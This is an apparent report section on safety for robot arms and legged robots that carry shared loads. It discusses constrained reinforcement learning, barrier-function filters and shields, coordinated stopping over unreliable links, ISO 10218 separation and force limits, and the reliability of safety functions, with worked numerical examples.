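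Noise also limits how small a fault the comparison can detect. With the 5 mm cameras above, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the estimates differed by 21 mm. Noise alone would trigger it about once in 370 readings, or every 12 seconds at 30 readings a second. A 21 mm difference is also enough to put 420 N on a load held by the stiff pair, so the alarm would go off too often to be practical and still fail to protect the load. Separate cameras can also fail together if they face the same glare or run the same faulty software.

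Engineers can combine data from several cameras into one estimate and send it to every arm. All the arms then use the same estimate, and the software can reject data from one faulty camera. But the computer and network become shared points of failure. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (2018) describes agents that learn when to share correct observations with partners whose observations are wrong. This method also depends on communication.

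Each arm can also check the shared estimate against its own joint sensors. While a grip holds, the load should not move relative to the gripper. If the estimate jumps by 2 cm but the gripper hasn't moved, either the camera is wrong or the load has slipped. This check needs no link and could also catch slow drift, but it would miss an offset already present when the arm took hold. As with a watchdog timer, an alarm from one arm must also stop the others.

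## Safety constraints inside and outside the policy

An alarm prevents harm only if something then changes how the arms move. Engineers can try to train safe responses into the policy, or they can add a separate safety filter that checks the policy's commands while the arms run. Researchers call both kinds of controller safe, but in different senses. Training can make unsafe behaviour rare on average in the simulator, while a filter can enforce a stated limit whatever the policy has learned, as long as the filter's assumptions about the robots and their surroundings hold.

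### Training with a cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the simulator computes a cost as well as a reward at each step, for example a cost of 1 whenever an arm enters a forbidden area. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this idea to teams. Their agents solve the problem

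maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ)] ≤ cⁱ for every agent i

E is the average over many episodes, R is the team's reward, Cⁱ is agent i's cost, cⁱ is its limit, and γ again gives later steps less weight. The team's joint behaviour must satisfy the limits because actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars entering a junction, each unaware of the other.

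The main algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for a policy close to its old one, with a higher predicted reward and a predicted cost below the limit. If the proposed step fails these checks on the training data, the algorithm shortens it. If the algorithm still can't meet the limit, it takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

A simpler version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises

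J_R − λ(J_C − c)

where J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. The algorithm raises the weight λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the cost is below. This spares engineers from choosing a fixed penalty by trial and error, but the cost can exceed the limit while λ is still adjusting.

The two-arm test was a simulated peg-in-hole task with Franka arms, with a cost of 1 for each step the peg was in an unsafe area around the hole. Over five training runs, both algorithms brought the cost almost to zero, while the methods trained without a cost limit far exceeded the limit. The cost depends only on the peg's position, so a peg jammed in the hole with 100 N of sideways force adds no extra cost if its position is acceptable.

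### What a limit on the average permits

The cost limit in the peg-in-hole task was 30. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gu and colleagues list, an episode that is unsafe at every step has a total cost of about 100, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A team could therefore spend 30% of its episodes entirely in the unsafe area and the rest entirely outside it without exceeding the limit. The trained policies did far better than this.

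An average also hides how severe individual violations are. Suppose an engineer limits the average peak force on a beam to 50 N. A policy that squeezes with 40 N in 999 lifts and 500 N in one averages about 40.5 N, so it meets the limit. A policy that squeezes with 55 N every time exceeds the limit, although it may never break anything.

A limit on the average of the worst 1% of lifts would be stricter. In this example, the worst ten lifts average 86 N, so the policy with the 500 N squeeze would fail. But a policy can only learn from events that occur in its training data. MACPO's listed batch size is 16,000 steps, or eight full episodes of the peg-in-hole task, so an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes would appear in fewer than 1% of such batches.

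### What the proof covers

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit after every update. This version uses the exact long-term value of every action in every state and restricts how much each policy changes in every state. MACPO estimates these values from samples and restricts only the average change, so it can produce a policy that exceeds a cost limit, which is why it needs the recovery step. The proof also assumes that the starting policy meets the limits, but the experiments started from unsafe policies.

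The expected cost depends on how the robots and their surroundings respond to each action, and the proof assumes that these responses stay the same. If a faulty link stops messages from arriving, the same policy can produce different motions and a different cost, so even the idealised algorithm offers no guarantee for a fault that was absent from training.

Adding link failures to the training doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose the link is dead in 20% of training episodes. The team's cost is 5 when the link works and 100 when it doesn't, because the team is then unsafe at every step. The average cost is 24 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100), which is still below the limit of 30. It is better to set a separate limit for episodes with a dead link, which is possible because the method allows several costs per agent. Gu and colleagues write that their benchmark still works well with limited bandwidth or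 broken joints, but they report no test of either.

### Carrying a payload through a gate

More recently, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two four-legged robots to carry a payload together through a 1.5 m gate (*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They set one cost limit for the pair and divided it between the robots. A robot with a larger share can make larger changes to its policy during training and may take the lead, so a search procedure kept adjusting the shares to find the best division.

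The table shows results from 30 simulated runs per method. The first two methods subtract penalties from the reward instead of setting a limit.

| Method | Runs with a collision (%) | Runs that reached the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, one policy for both robots | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Penalties, separate policies | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Cost limit split equally | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 6.7 |
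| Cost limit with adjusted shares | 0.0 | 100.0 |

MACPO avoided every collision but reached the target in only two runs, so its collision rate alone would be misleading. Lei and colleagues' method avoided collisions and finished the task. That is a clear improvement, but 30 runs in one simulated scene aren't enough to establish that collisions are rare.

The training also imposed a cost when the two robots' velocity commands pointed in opposite directions along the payload. This discourages some squeezing and stretching, but it is crude. Commands of 0.3 and 0.1 m/s in the same direction incur no cost, although the spacing between the robots changes by 20 cm every second. Commands of 0.01 m/s in opposite directions incur the full cost, although the spacing changes only one-tenth as fast. The formula also uses the robots' commands, not their actual motion, so a stalled robot incurs no cost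 if its command still points forward.

In hardware tests, two Go2 robots carried a 1.2 m object through a narrower gate, a corridor with a corner, and a field of obstacles. Motion capture supplied their positions. Lei and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or any tests with faults.

### Barrier functions

A safety filter allows or blocks each command from the policy before the robot carries it out. Luo and colleagues use a simple filter in their two-arm lift that discards abrupt commands. More elaborate filters use a model to predict what a command will do.

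One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the edge of safety. For an arm near a person, h could be the distance between them minus a required minimum. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the arm gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 2 per second, the gap may shrink at 1 m/s when h is 0.5 m, but only at 0.2 m/s when h is 0.1 m. If the policy's command meets this condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest command that does, usually by solving a small optimisation problem.

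The condition accounts for the person's movement. If h is 0.5 m and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster. If it can't, no available command satisfies the condition, and the filter needs a fallback.

Gu and colleagues object that barrier methods need specific assumptions about how the system moves. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) raise a related objection to OptLayer, an earlier filter that also picks the closest safe command. Its guarantee requires an exact solution within the available time, and constraints that cover unknown human movement are hard to write. Such filters can still be useful, but an engineer has to justify the model and the response to a failed calculation.

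### Reachable sets and a backup motion

Thumm and Althoff's filter, which they call a shield, calculates a person's reachable set instead of predicting exactly what the person will do. This set contains every position that any part of the person's body could reach in a given time, assuming that no joint in the body moves faster than 2 m/s.

The policy chooses a new target for the arm's joints five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. In each 4 ms cycle, the shield does the following:

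1. It takes the next small step of the planned motion and adds a braking motion that ends in a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space the arm could sweep through during this motion and the space the person could reach.
3. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm may take the step. If they do, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterward. It can therefore always stop before a person could reach it, whatever the policy does. At the listed limits, a joint moving at 2 radians a second needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. A person moving at 2 m/s covers about 45 cm in that time, so the shield has to leave a large gap.

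In simulation, a six-joint arm worked at the same table as a person animated from motion-capture data. With random targets, an unshielded policy had dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes. In a second experiment, where the person blocked the shortest path, the unshielded policy still had dangerous collisions in about 25% of episodes late in training. The shielded policy had no dangerous collisions in either experiment.

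The shield didn't reduce success. With random targets, the shielded and unshielded policies both succeeded in about 65% of episodes. When the person blocked the path, only the shielded policy learned to go around them, perhaps because collisions no longer cut its training episodes short. In about 10% of episodes with random targets, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

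The guarantee depends on the 2 m/s limit, a known maximum error in the person's measured position, and the arm following its planned motion exactly. A knocked camera could push the position error above that maximum without the shield detecting it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the human movement used in the simulations, which was a single recording with small changes in position and timing.

This shield also prevents all contact with a moving arm, so it can't be used for tasks where the arm is meant to touch someone. *ContactRL* (2025) addresses safe learning for contact between people and robots, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) surveys methods for contact tasks more broadly.

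### How often the shield intervenes

Frequent emergency braking is unpleasant for people and strains the machine. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often it happened in a simulated reaching task near a person. Their shield triggered the backup motion in up to 7.5% of the policy's steps early in training and in 2.5% after training, which is ten interventions in a full 400-step episode.

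Penalising the policy for triggering the shield worked poorly in a navigation task with moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 led the policy to avoid the shield but neglect its task. Thumm and colleagues instead checked the policy's entire next action, not just its first few milliseconds. If the action might trigger the shield, the software either tried random alternatives until one passed or moved the target to a nearby point that seemed clear. Both methods reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps in the reaching task, with little or no loss of performance.

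They also tried constrained reinforcement learning, counting each shield intervention as a cost while the shield kept running. This failed to learn a policy that did the reaching task well with few interventions. But in the navigation tasks it reduced presses of the wrong button, which the shield could not prevent. Training and filtering can therefore complement each other, with the filter enforcing the limits that matter most for safety.

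The shield's proof assumes that a stopped robot stays safe. This assumption fails for the button rule because a button could become the wrong one at the moment the robot touched it, putting even a stationary robot in violation. Thumm and colleagues therefore left the buttons out of the shield. The assumption also fails when an arm stops while its partner keeps pulling on a shared load.

### Filters on a shared object

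Filters that each work correctly on their own arm can together create a new hazard. Suppose two arms carry a beam lengthwise at 0.25 m/s, and each has its own filter. A person approaches the front arm, so its filter slows it by 20%, to 0.20 m/s. Nobody is near the rear arm, so its filter leaves it at 0.25 m/s. After 250 ms, the grippers are 12.5 mm too close together. By the stiffness rule, the soft pair of arms would then squeeze the beam with about 19 N, and the stiff pair with 250 N.

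Lower intervention rates make it less common for a filter to change only one arm's motion, but they don't make the effects less severe. Suppose each of two arms makes five decisions a second, and its filter intervenes independently in 2.5% of them. At least one filter would intervene about every four seconds, and nearly 99% of those interventions would affect only one arm. At a rate of 0.25%, an intervention would occur about every 40 seconds. Real interventions would coincide more often when a person stands near both arms, but many would still affect only one.

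A joint filter can avoid this by checking both arms' commands together. It could use the barrier function h = F_max − F, where F is the squeezing force. Since F grows at the stiffness k times the speed at which the grippers close on each other, the condition becomes

closing speed ≤ α(F_max − F)/k

With a force limit of 100 N, a current force of 60 N and α = 5 per second, the stiff arms are allowed to close at up to 10 mm/s and the soft arms at up to 133 mm/s. The filter could slow the whole team for a person while keeping the closing speed within the allowed value.

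However, the filter needs data on the motion of both arms, which it won't have if the link fails. Assuming the worst case, as the shield does with people, doesn't work here because an arm can't keep its distance from a partner that holds the same beam. If the partner could be moving at any speed from zero to 250 mm/s, the mismatch could be at least 125 mm/s, whatever the other arm's speed. In the stiff pair, that would raise the force from 60 N to 100 N in 16 ms.

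### Ways to make a filter work for a team

**Local force limits.** Each arm can limit its own force without a link. The 1 cm cap on the distance between a soft arm's target and its gripper limits the spring force to 30 N, even if the partner stalls or the partner's filter stops it. Softer arms also give other protections more time to act. In the example above, the soft pair would take about 210 ms to reach 100 N instead of 16 ms.

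The limit is harder to choose when the robots hold the load up by squeezing it. With a 30 N limit, they would drop the 15 kg box held between flat pads. For a heavy, fragile object, there may be no limit that allows enough force to hold it and also prevents damage.

**Coordinated backup motions.** Thumm and Althoff's shield keeps an arm on its planned path while braking it. A team of arms can do the same by planning the load's motion, calculating each gripper's path from it, and slowing every arm's progress along its path by the same proportion. This keeps the spacing between the grippers correct throughout the stop. The team would verify this coordinated backup motion before each step, as the shield does for one arm.

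The arms still have to start braking together, or the spacing will be wrong. Both arms can store the backup, along with a preset time to start it if no new permission arrives. But a permission may reach one arm and not the other. Confirmations don't fully solve this, because the last confirmation can also get lost. Local force limits are therefore necessary for cases where only one arm starts the backup.

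A larger safety margin lets the team start slowing sooner, so it can brake more gently and a small timing difference between robots does less harm. It also allows for delay. If a person's measured position may be 100 ms older than the filter assumes, a person moving at 2 m/s could be 20 cm closer than the filter calculates.

The margin must also cover the load. If one arm loses its grip on the 2 m board held near its middle, the far end could swing anywhere within 1.25 m of the other gripper. A margin covering this whole area would protect people from the swing, but it might stop the team whenever anyone is nearby. A large load can also hide a person from the camera. Thumm and colleagues note that a filter can account for unseen obstacles but becomes more restrictive as a result. In their navigation tests, they instead gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle.

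Of these measures, a local force limit is the most important when the communication link is faulty, because it still works when the arms have no information about each other. It doesn't keep the load away from people, so it complements the other two.

### Checking the motion before it starts

Engineers can also use a learned policy to plan a motion and inspect the result before any robot moves. *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) does this for up to eight arms in one workspace. The arms must reach 40 positions, each with a required orientation, as they might when welding a car body. Any arm can do any task in any order, so the planner must assign and order the tasks and find collision-free paths. Lai and colleagues note that engineers often spend hundreds or thousands of hours planning such motions by hand.

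The policy is a graph neural network in which each arm, task and obstacle is a node, and the edges between nodes carry information such as relative position. It learns once how an arm should avoid an obstacle or approach a task, then applies this to every arm. Every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, it chooses a velocity for each of up to 56 joints. The simulator limits speed and acceleration, and if a command would make an arm collide, it holds that arm still for the step.

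The policy earns reward for each completed task and loses some for each arm that would have collided. Random exploration rarely completes a task early in training, so the researchers also made copies of failed attempts and moved some of the tasks to places the arms had reached. They trained the policy on random layouts with 30 box-shaped obstacles. It took 6 to 24 hours to learn to complete 95% of tasks and kept improving for another two to six days.

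After training, the software runs the policy step by step in the simulator and records the complete motion. A person or another program can then inspect, reject or smooth it. With eight arms and 40 tasks, each step takes about 0.3 ms on a graphics processor, so planning a motion that lasts several seconds takes a fraction of that time.

RoboBallet produced its plans quickly, and in a simplified comparison with four arms and 20 tasks, they lasted about as long as those from a conventional planner that tried every task order. The comparison isn't exact, because the conventional planner ignored collisions between arms but had to reach each target precisely, while RoboBallet's arms only had to come within 2.5 cm and 15 degrees. In another test with 20 tasks, doubling the arms from four to eight cut the average time from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds, a 40% reduction that Lai and colleagues report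 as 60%. Using RoboBallet to choose better positions for the arms cut the time by up to 33%.

Four real arms also carried out a planned motion after the researchers smoothed it. The researchers had trained that policy to keep a 1 cm margin for extra safety. The paper describes this as a demonstration and doesn't give a collision rate for repeated runs. The method also has not been proven to find a plan whenever one exists. This matters less for safety than it would if the policy controlled the arms directly, because the arms can stay still when the planner fails.

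Inspection works well in a shared workspace because it mainly has to check whether two things will collide. A simulator that models only positions can do this if the real arms follow the plan closely. If a person approaches, a filter can slow every arm along its planned path by the same proportion, and the arms will still pass through the positions that the software checked.

This simulator doesn't model force, so a plan that squeezes a shared beam with 500 N could look the same as one that holds it gently. RoboBallet's 2.5 cm tolerance is harmless when an arm approaches a separate task and makes its final adjustment later, but a 2.5 cm error in gripper spacing is enough to produce that 500 N with the stiff arms. Holding one arm still to avoid a collision would increase that force.

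Engineers could extend the inspection by adding the load to the plan and checking that the gripper spacing stays correct. This would catch a bad plan before it reached the robots, but not a slipping grip, an incorrect mass estimate or an arm that falls behind. Lai and colleagues leave manipulation to future work. They also suggest that RoboBallet could quickly reassign a failed robot's tasks, which is an advantage when each arm works separately. If the failed arm is holding one end of a beam, a new plan for the remaining arms must still account for its grip on the beam.

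## Stopping and contact limits when people are near

Engineers who plan for machine faults often start with the rule that a machine should stop whenever a fault is suspected. This works when standing still is a safe state, meaning one that the robots can enter and hold after a fault without endangering anyone. A single arm behind a fence is usually in a safe state once it has stopped, but several arms holding a load near people may not be.

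The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, including the workpieces, so a beam that two arms carry counts as part of the machine.

### When stopping makes things worse

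When several arms hold one load, a stop has to reach all of them. If the left arm detects a motor fault and brakes as designed but the right arm keeps moving, the force on the beam grows. Part 2 has a clause on an emergency stop's span of control, which means the machines that one button stops, and for a shared load that span has to include the whole team.

Stopping both arms together doesn't free a person whom the load has pinned against a wall. If the arms are pressing with 100 N when their brakes lock, the force stays near 100 N until someone frees the person. Systems that monitor distance usually assume that a stopped robot is safe. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Clara Vu of Veo Robotics explains that the method treats only a moving robot as hazardous.

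The arms could relieve the pressure by backing up along the path they just travelled. If the person's body didn't compress at all, the soft pair of arms would have to back up about 17 mm to remove 100 N, and the stiff pair just over 1 mm. Both arms would have to move together, and nobody could be standing behind them. If a rescuer releases one arm's brakes by hand, that arm drops its share of the weight, so someone has to support the load first.

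A power cut rules out any option that needs motors. A gripper that holds with an electromagnet lets go at once, and one that uses suction may let go soon after. Springs or self-locking screws keep a gripper closed without power. A table in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, links the standard's clauses to European law and lists the general clause on grippers and other tools under both power failure and falling objects.

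Two arms that hold a box by pressing pads against its sides can drop it when the power fails, even if they have good grippers. Suppose the arms are pressing with 200 N when the power fails, and the box needs 150 N. The brakes lock the joints, and only the slight bending of the arms keeps the pads pressed against the box. With an assumed structural stiffness of 200,000 N/m, the spare 50 N disappears if the pads move apart by 0.25 mm, which a little play in the brakes could allow.

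*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers must now design an arm to hold a safe position when power fails. An arm could plausibly meet that requirement and still shift by a quarter of a millimetre.

Many walking robots fall over without power. If one of the two humanoids that carried a box in work by Pandit and colleagues switched off, it would fall and might pull the box or its partner down with it. The safe state for such a team may be with the box on the floor and both robots sitting beside it. Reaching that state takes several seconds of controlled motion, which depends on batteries, sensors and perhaps the policy that has just failed.

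### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Effect on a shared load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and brakes stop the arm | Each arm stops in its own time and may leave its path |
| 1 | The controller brakes the arm, then power goes off | The arms can stay in step while braking, but brakes and grippers must then hold the load |
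| 2 | The controller brakes the arm, and power stays on | The arms can keep adjusting their grip, but only while the controllers work |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors unpowered. Category 1 is usually better for a shared load because a category 0 stop can halt the arms at different times. Suppose two arms are moving at 0.25 m/s when a category 0 stop brings one to rest in 0.1 seconds and the other in 0.3 seconds. If each slows evenly, they travel 12.5 mm and 37.5 mm before stopping. By the stiffness rule, the 25 mm difference could put 500 N on a beam held by the stiff pair.

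Part 1 now includes safety functions that limit an arm's stopping time and stopping distance. Two arms can both stay within these limits and still stop differently, as the arms in the example would with a 40 mm limit. Hartmann and colleagues explain that manufacturers of robots without these functions must measure stopping at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and reach. Those measurements describe an arm on its own and may not hold when another arm is pulling on it.

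ISO 10218 also has clauses on a normal stop, which an operator might use at the end of a shift. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, explains that this stop should not release the load unintentionally and should give operators less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

### Stopping together without a link

When the communication link fails, no arm can signal the others to stop. Each arm therefore needs its own timer, a stopping path shared with the other arms beforehand, and a gripper that holds without power.

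Suppose a controller sends two arms a message every 20 ms permitting them to move, and each arm brakes if it receives no message for 100 ms. The arms carry a beam lengthwise at 0.25 m/s. If the controller fails, both arms will have received their last message at nearly the same time, so they brake almost together.

The result is worse if only the left arm's link fails. The left arm brakes 100 ms after its last permission. The controller waits about as long for the left arm's reply before it stops sending permission to the right arm, whose timer must then also run out. The right arm therefore brakes about 100 ms after the left one, and the mismatch is again 25 mm. The controller could send the right arm a direct stop command, but that message might also get lost.

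A better method gives both arms a shared braking deadline. Each message extends the deadline by at most 20 ms, and the controller sends the next extension only after both arms have confirmed the last one. If the left arm misses an extension that the right arm receives, the controller sends no more, so the arms start braking at most 20 ms apart. This limits the position mismatch to 5 mm and the resulting force to 7.5 N for the soft pair and 100 N for the stiff pair.

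The deadline can still be set about 100 ms ahead, which leaves time to resend a lost message. This method needs synchronised clocks and a round-trip time under 20 ms. It can't remove the last 5 mm, so each arm still needs a local force limit.

A longer timeout means that lost messages stop the arms less often, but the arms may keep moving for longer after a person appears. Suppose an arm uses the simple timer and the link loses 1% of messages independently. With a 60 ms timeout, three missing messages in a row stop the arm, which happens about every 5.6 hours. With a 100 ms timeout, it takes five in a row, which happens about once in six years. Bursts of lost messages make stops far more frequent than these figures suggest, and a 150 ms outage triggers either timer.

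The arms must also brake along the same path. If the path changes while the link is failing, one arm may have the new path and the other the old one. Numbering the paths solves this, provided that each arm brakes along the last path that both have confirmed. After a stop, if one arm's link returns and that arm resumes alone, it pulls against the other, which is still stopped. Part 1 now includes a restart interlock, which prevents automatic restarting. For a shared load, one reset should release all the arms together.

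### Keeping a monitored distance

ISO 10218 describes two main ways for people to share space with a robot that is working on its own. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it reaches anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit or press. In a third method, hand-guided control, a person steers the robot directly.

These methods were previously in a separate specification for people and robots working together, ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016). Most of its requirements are now in Part 2. ISO still lists the specification as current but due for revision.

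The new edition applies in industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can qualify as collaborative. Two arms that are each suitable for work beside people could still be dangerous when they carry a sheet of steel between them. According to IBF Solutions, both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A machine that follows them is therefore legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

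In Part 2, the rules for the separation distance are in a mandatory annex. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, give guidance on the method as it stood in the earlier specification. For constant speeds, the formula is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time before the robot starts to brake, Tₛ is the time it takes to stop, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

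Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards arms that move at 0.5 m/s. The arms react in 0.1 seconds and then slow evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, covering 7.5 cm. If C and the two uncertainties add up to an assumed 20 cm, the required distance is

1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.2 ≈ 0.97 m

The person's movement accounts for about two thirds of this. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) likewise notes that the person's movement and the robot's stopping distance dominate in practice.

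During any extra reaction time, both the person and the arms keep moving. Another 100 ms therefore adds

0.1 × (1.6 + 0.5) = 0.21 m

and the required distance rises to about 1.18 m. A timeout counts towards the reaction time if the arms depend on a message to stop, because that message may be the one that gets lost.

The distance must be measured from the workpiece as well as from the robot. A preview of the 2016 specification on Certifico's website defines it as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving hazardous part of the "robot system". ISO's current definitions include the workpiece in a robot application but not in a robot system. If a beam extends 1 m beyond the gripper, a distance measured from the gripper could leave a person next to the end of the beam.

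*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field. The system scales the robot's speed by a factor that rises linearly from 0 at the edge of the protective field to 1 at the edge of the warning field. If those edges are at 1 m and 2 m, the robot moves at half speed when a person is 1.5 m away. A team that shares a load should use one factor for every arm, based on whichever part of the team or load is closest to the person.

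Simple monitoring can stop robots more often than necessary. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that standard systems assume the person moves at a constant speed. Their safety filters also use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance during a stop. Of the two versions they tested on a UR10e arm, the one that adjusted the arm's speed and limited departures from its path had a 63% lower average path error. Staying on the path matters even more when arms share a load, because an arm that swerves around a person pulls on the other arm. However, the real-robot tests used only one arm.

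### Limiting force and pressure

A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* notes that only power and force limiting allows contact with a moving robot. Contact can be quasi-static, where the robot clamps part of the body, perhaps against a wall, or transient, where it bumps a body part that is free to move away.

The table gives some of the force limits in the 2016 specification.

| Body region | Clamped (N) | Free to move away (N) |
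|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 |

Designers should prevent contact with the head wherever practicable. This matters for carried loads, which may travel at head height. Designers should take current limits from the 2025 edition's informative annex, which provides guidance rather than binding requirements.

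Separate limits cover pressure, which depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. If the corner of a beam presses on someone's breastbone with 100 N over half a square centimetre, the force is below the chest limit, but the pressure is 200 N/cm², well above the 2016 limit of 120 N/cm² for clamped contact there. Padding the robots' arms does not reduce the pressure from a bare beam corner.

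When two arms and a load move as one mass, the effect of a collision depends on the body part. A simple model treats the body as a mass on a spring. The peak force is

F = v√(kμ), with 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot

where v is the closing speed and k is the stiffness of the body region. The 2016 specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If one arm acts like 10 kg, it reaches the 280 N limit at 0.63 m/s. Two such arms with a 20 kg load act like 40 kg, and they reach the limit at 0.40 m/s. The team therefore has to move about a third more slowly than a single arm.

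The extra mass lowers the speed limit for contact with a hand only from 1.36 to 1.33 m/s, using the specification's values of 0.6 kg for the hand's mass and 75,000 N/m for its stiffness. The change is small because the hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside in either case. However, this model assumes that the arms don't keep pushing after the impact and that the hand can move away.

The force on a clamped person depends less on mass than on how hard the arms can push. If two arms are each limited to 140 N and both push the same way, they can press on a trapped person's chest with 280 N, twice the limit for clamping. A monitor could add up the forces, but it needs a link to every arm. Without such a monitor, each of the two arms should be limited to 70 N, and arms in teams of three or four would need lower limits.

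Such a low limit can prevent the arms from holding the load. The 15 kg box held between flat pads needs about 150 N from each side. If someone's hand gets between a pad and the box, the full force acts on the hand and exceeds its 140 N limit. The only way to meet both requirements is to change the task, for example by adding handles, using pads with more friction or keeping hands away from the pads.

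If the arms went limp and let a 20 kg load rest on someone, its weight of about 196 N would exceed the limit for clamped contact on the abdomen. The arms must therefore keep carrying a load held above a person, even when they are controlled to avoid pushing.

### How reliable a safety function must be

Each of these protections depends on equipment that can fail. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

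| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the highest rate, about one every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times are for continuous operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a stop circuit no longer cuts the power. An accident happens only if someone needs that protection before the fault is found. If 1,000 machines each run for 4,000 hours a year at the highest failure rate for level d, we would expect four dangerous failures a year. A low failure rate alone is not enough to reach a performance level, which also depends on the design, including duplicate circuits and self-tests.

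According to IBF Solutions, Part 2's default level is d for a protective stop, which a sensor might trigger, and c for an emergency stop. Designers can choose another level if they justify it with a fuller risk assessment. IBF's article describes the annex with these levels as informative, but the contents page in BSI's edition lists it as normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it.

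Failure rates add up when a team needs several functions to work together. Suppose each arm's protective stop fails dangerously at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. A coordinated stop fails if either arm fails to stop, so its rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level c. The link and the controller add to this rate if the stop depends on them. A fault in a power supply that serves both arms could also disable both stops at once, and adding the arms' separate rates does not account for this common-cause failure.

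Part 1 allows a lower level for some small robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Class I robots have at most 10 kg of moving mass, 50 N of force and a speed of 250 mm/s, and their safety functions need only level b. All other robots are Class II and need level d. ISO defines the mass and maximum force for each arm, so two arms could each qualify as Class I and still press on a person with a combined 100 N. The engineer who combines them has to assess the whole application under Part 2.

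### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Ordinary network equipment rarely has a performance level, and a radio link can fail in many ways. Engineers therefore treat the network as untrusted and put the checks in the devices at each end, a design called a black channel. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now requires countermeasures against corrupted, delayed and masked messages. A masked message is one that a receiver mistakes for a genuine safety message.

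| Fault | Check by the receiving arm |
|---|---|
| Lost message | Timeout, plus a gap in the sequence numbers |
| Old message that arrives again | Sequence number no higher than the last one |
| Late message | Time stamp and timeout |
| Corrupted message | Checksum, a number calculated from the contents |
| Message from the wrong sender | Sender's identity, with a cryptographic signature if outsiders can reach the network |

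Suppose the arm has stopped after message 505, and the network then delivers an old copy of message 500, which permitted motion. The copy passes its checksum, but its sequence number shows that it is out of date. If every message is delayed by the same amount, the messages still arrive in order, so the arm also needs time stamps to detect the delay.

The length of the checksum matters too. If a controller sends 50 messages a second to each of two arms and one in 1,000 arrives corrupted, the arms receive 360 corrupted messages an hour. If the errors are random, a 16-bit checksum misses one in 65,536, or about one a week. A 32-bit checksum misses one in 4.3 billion, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. That rate is low enough even for level e if no other failures are counted, and not every missed error would be dangerous.

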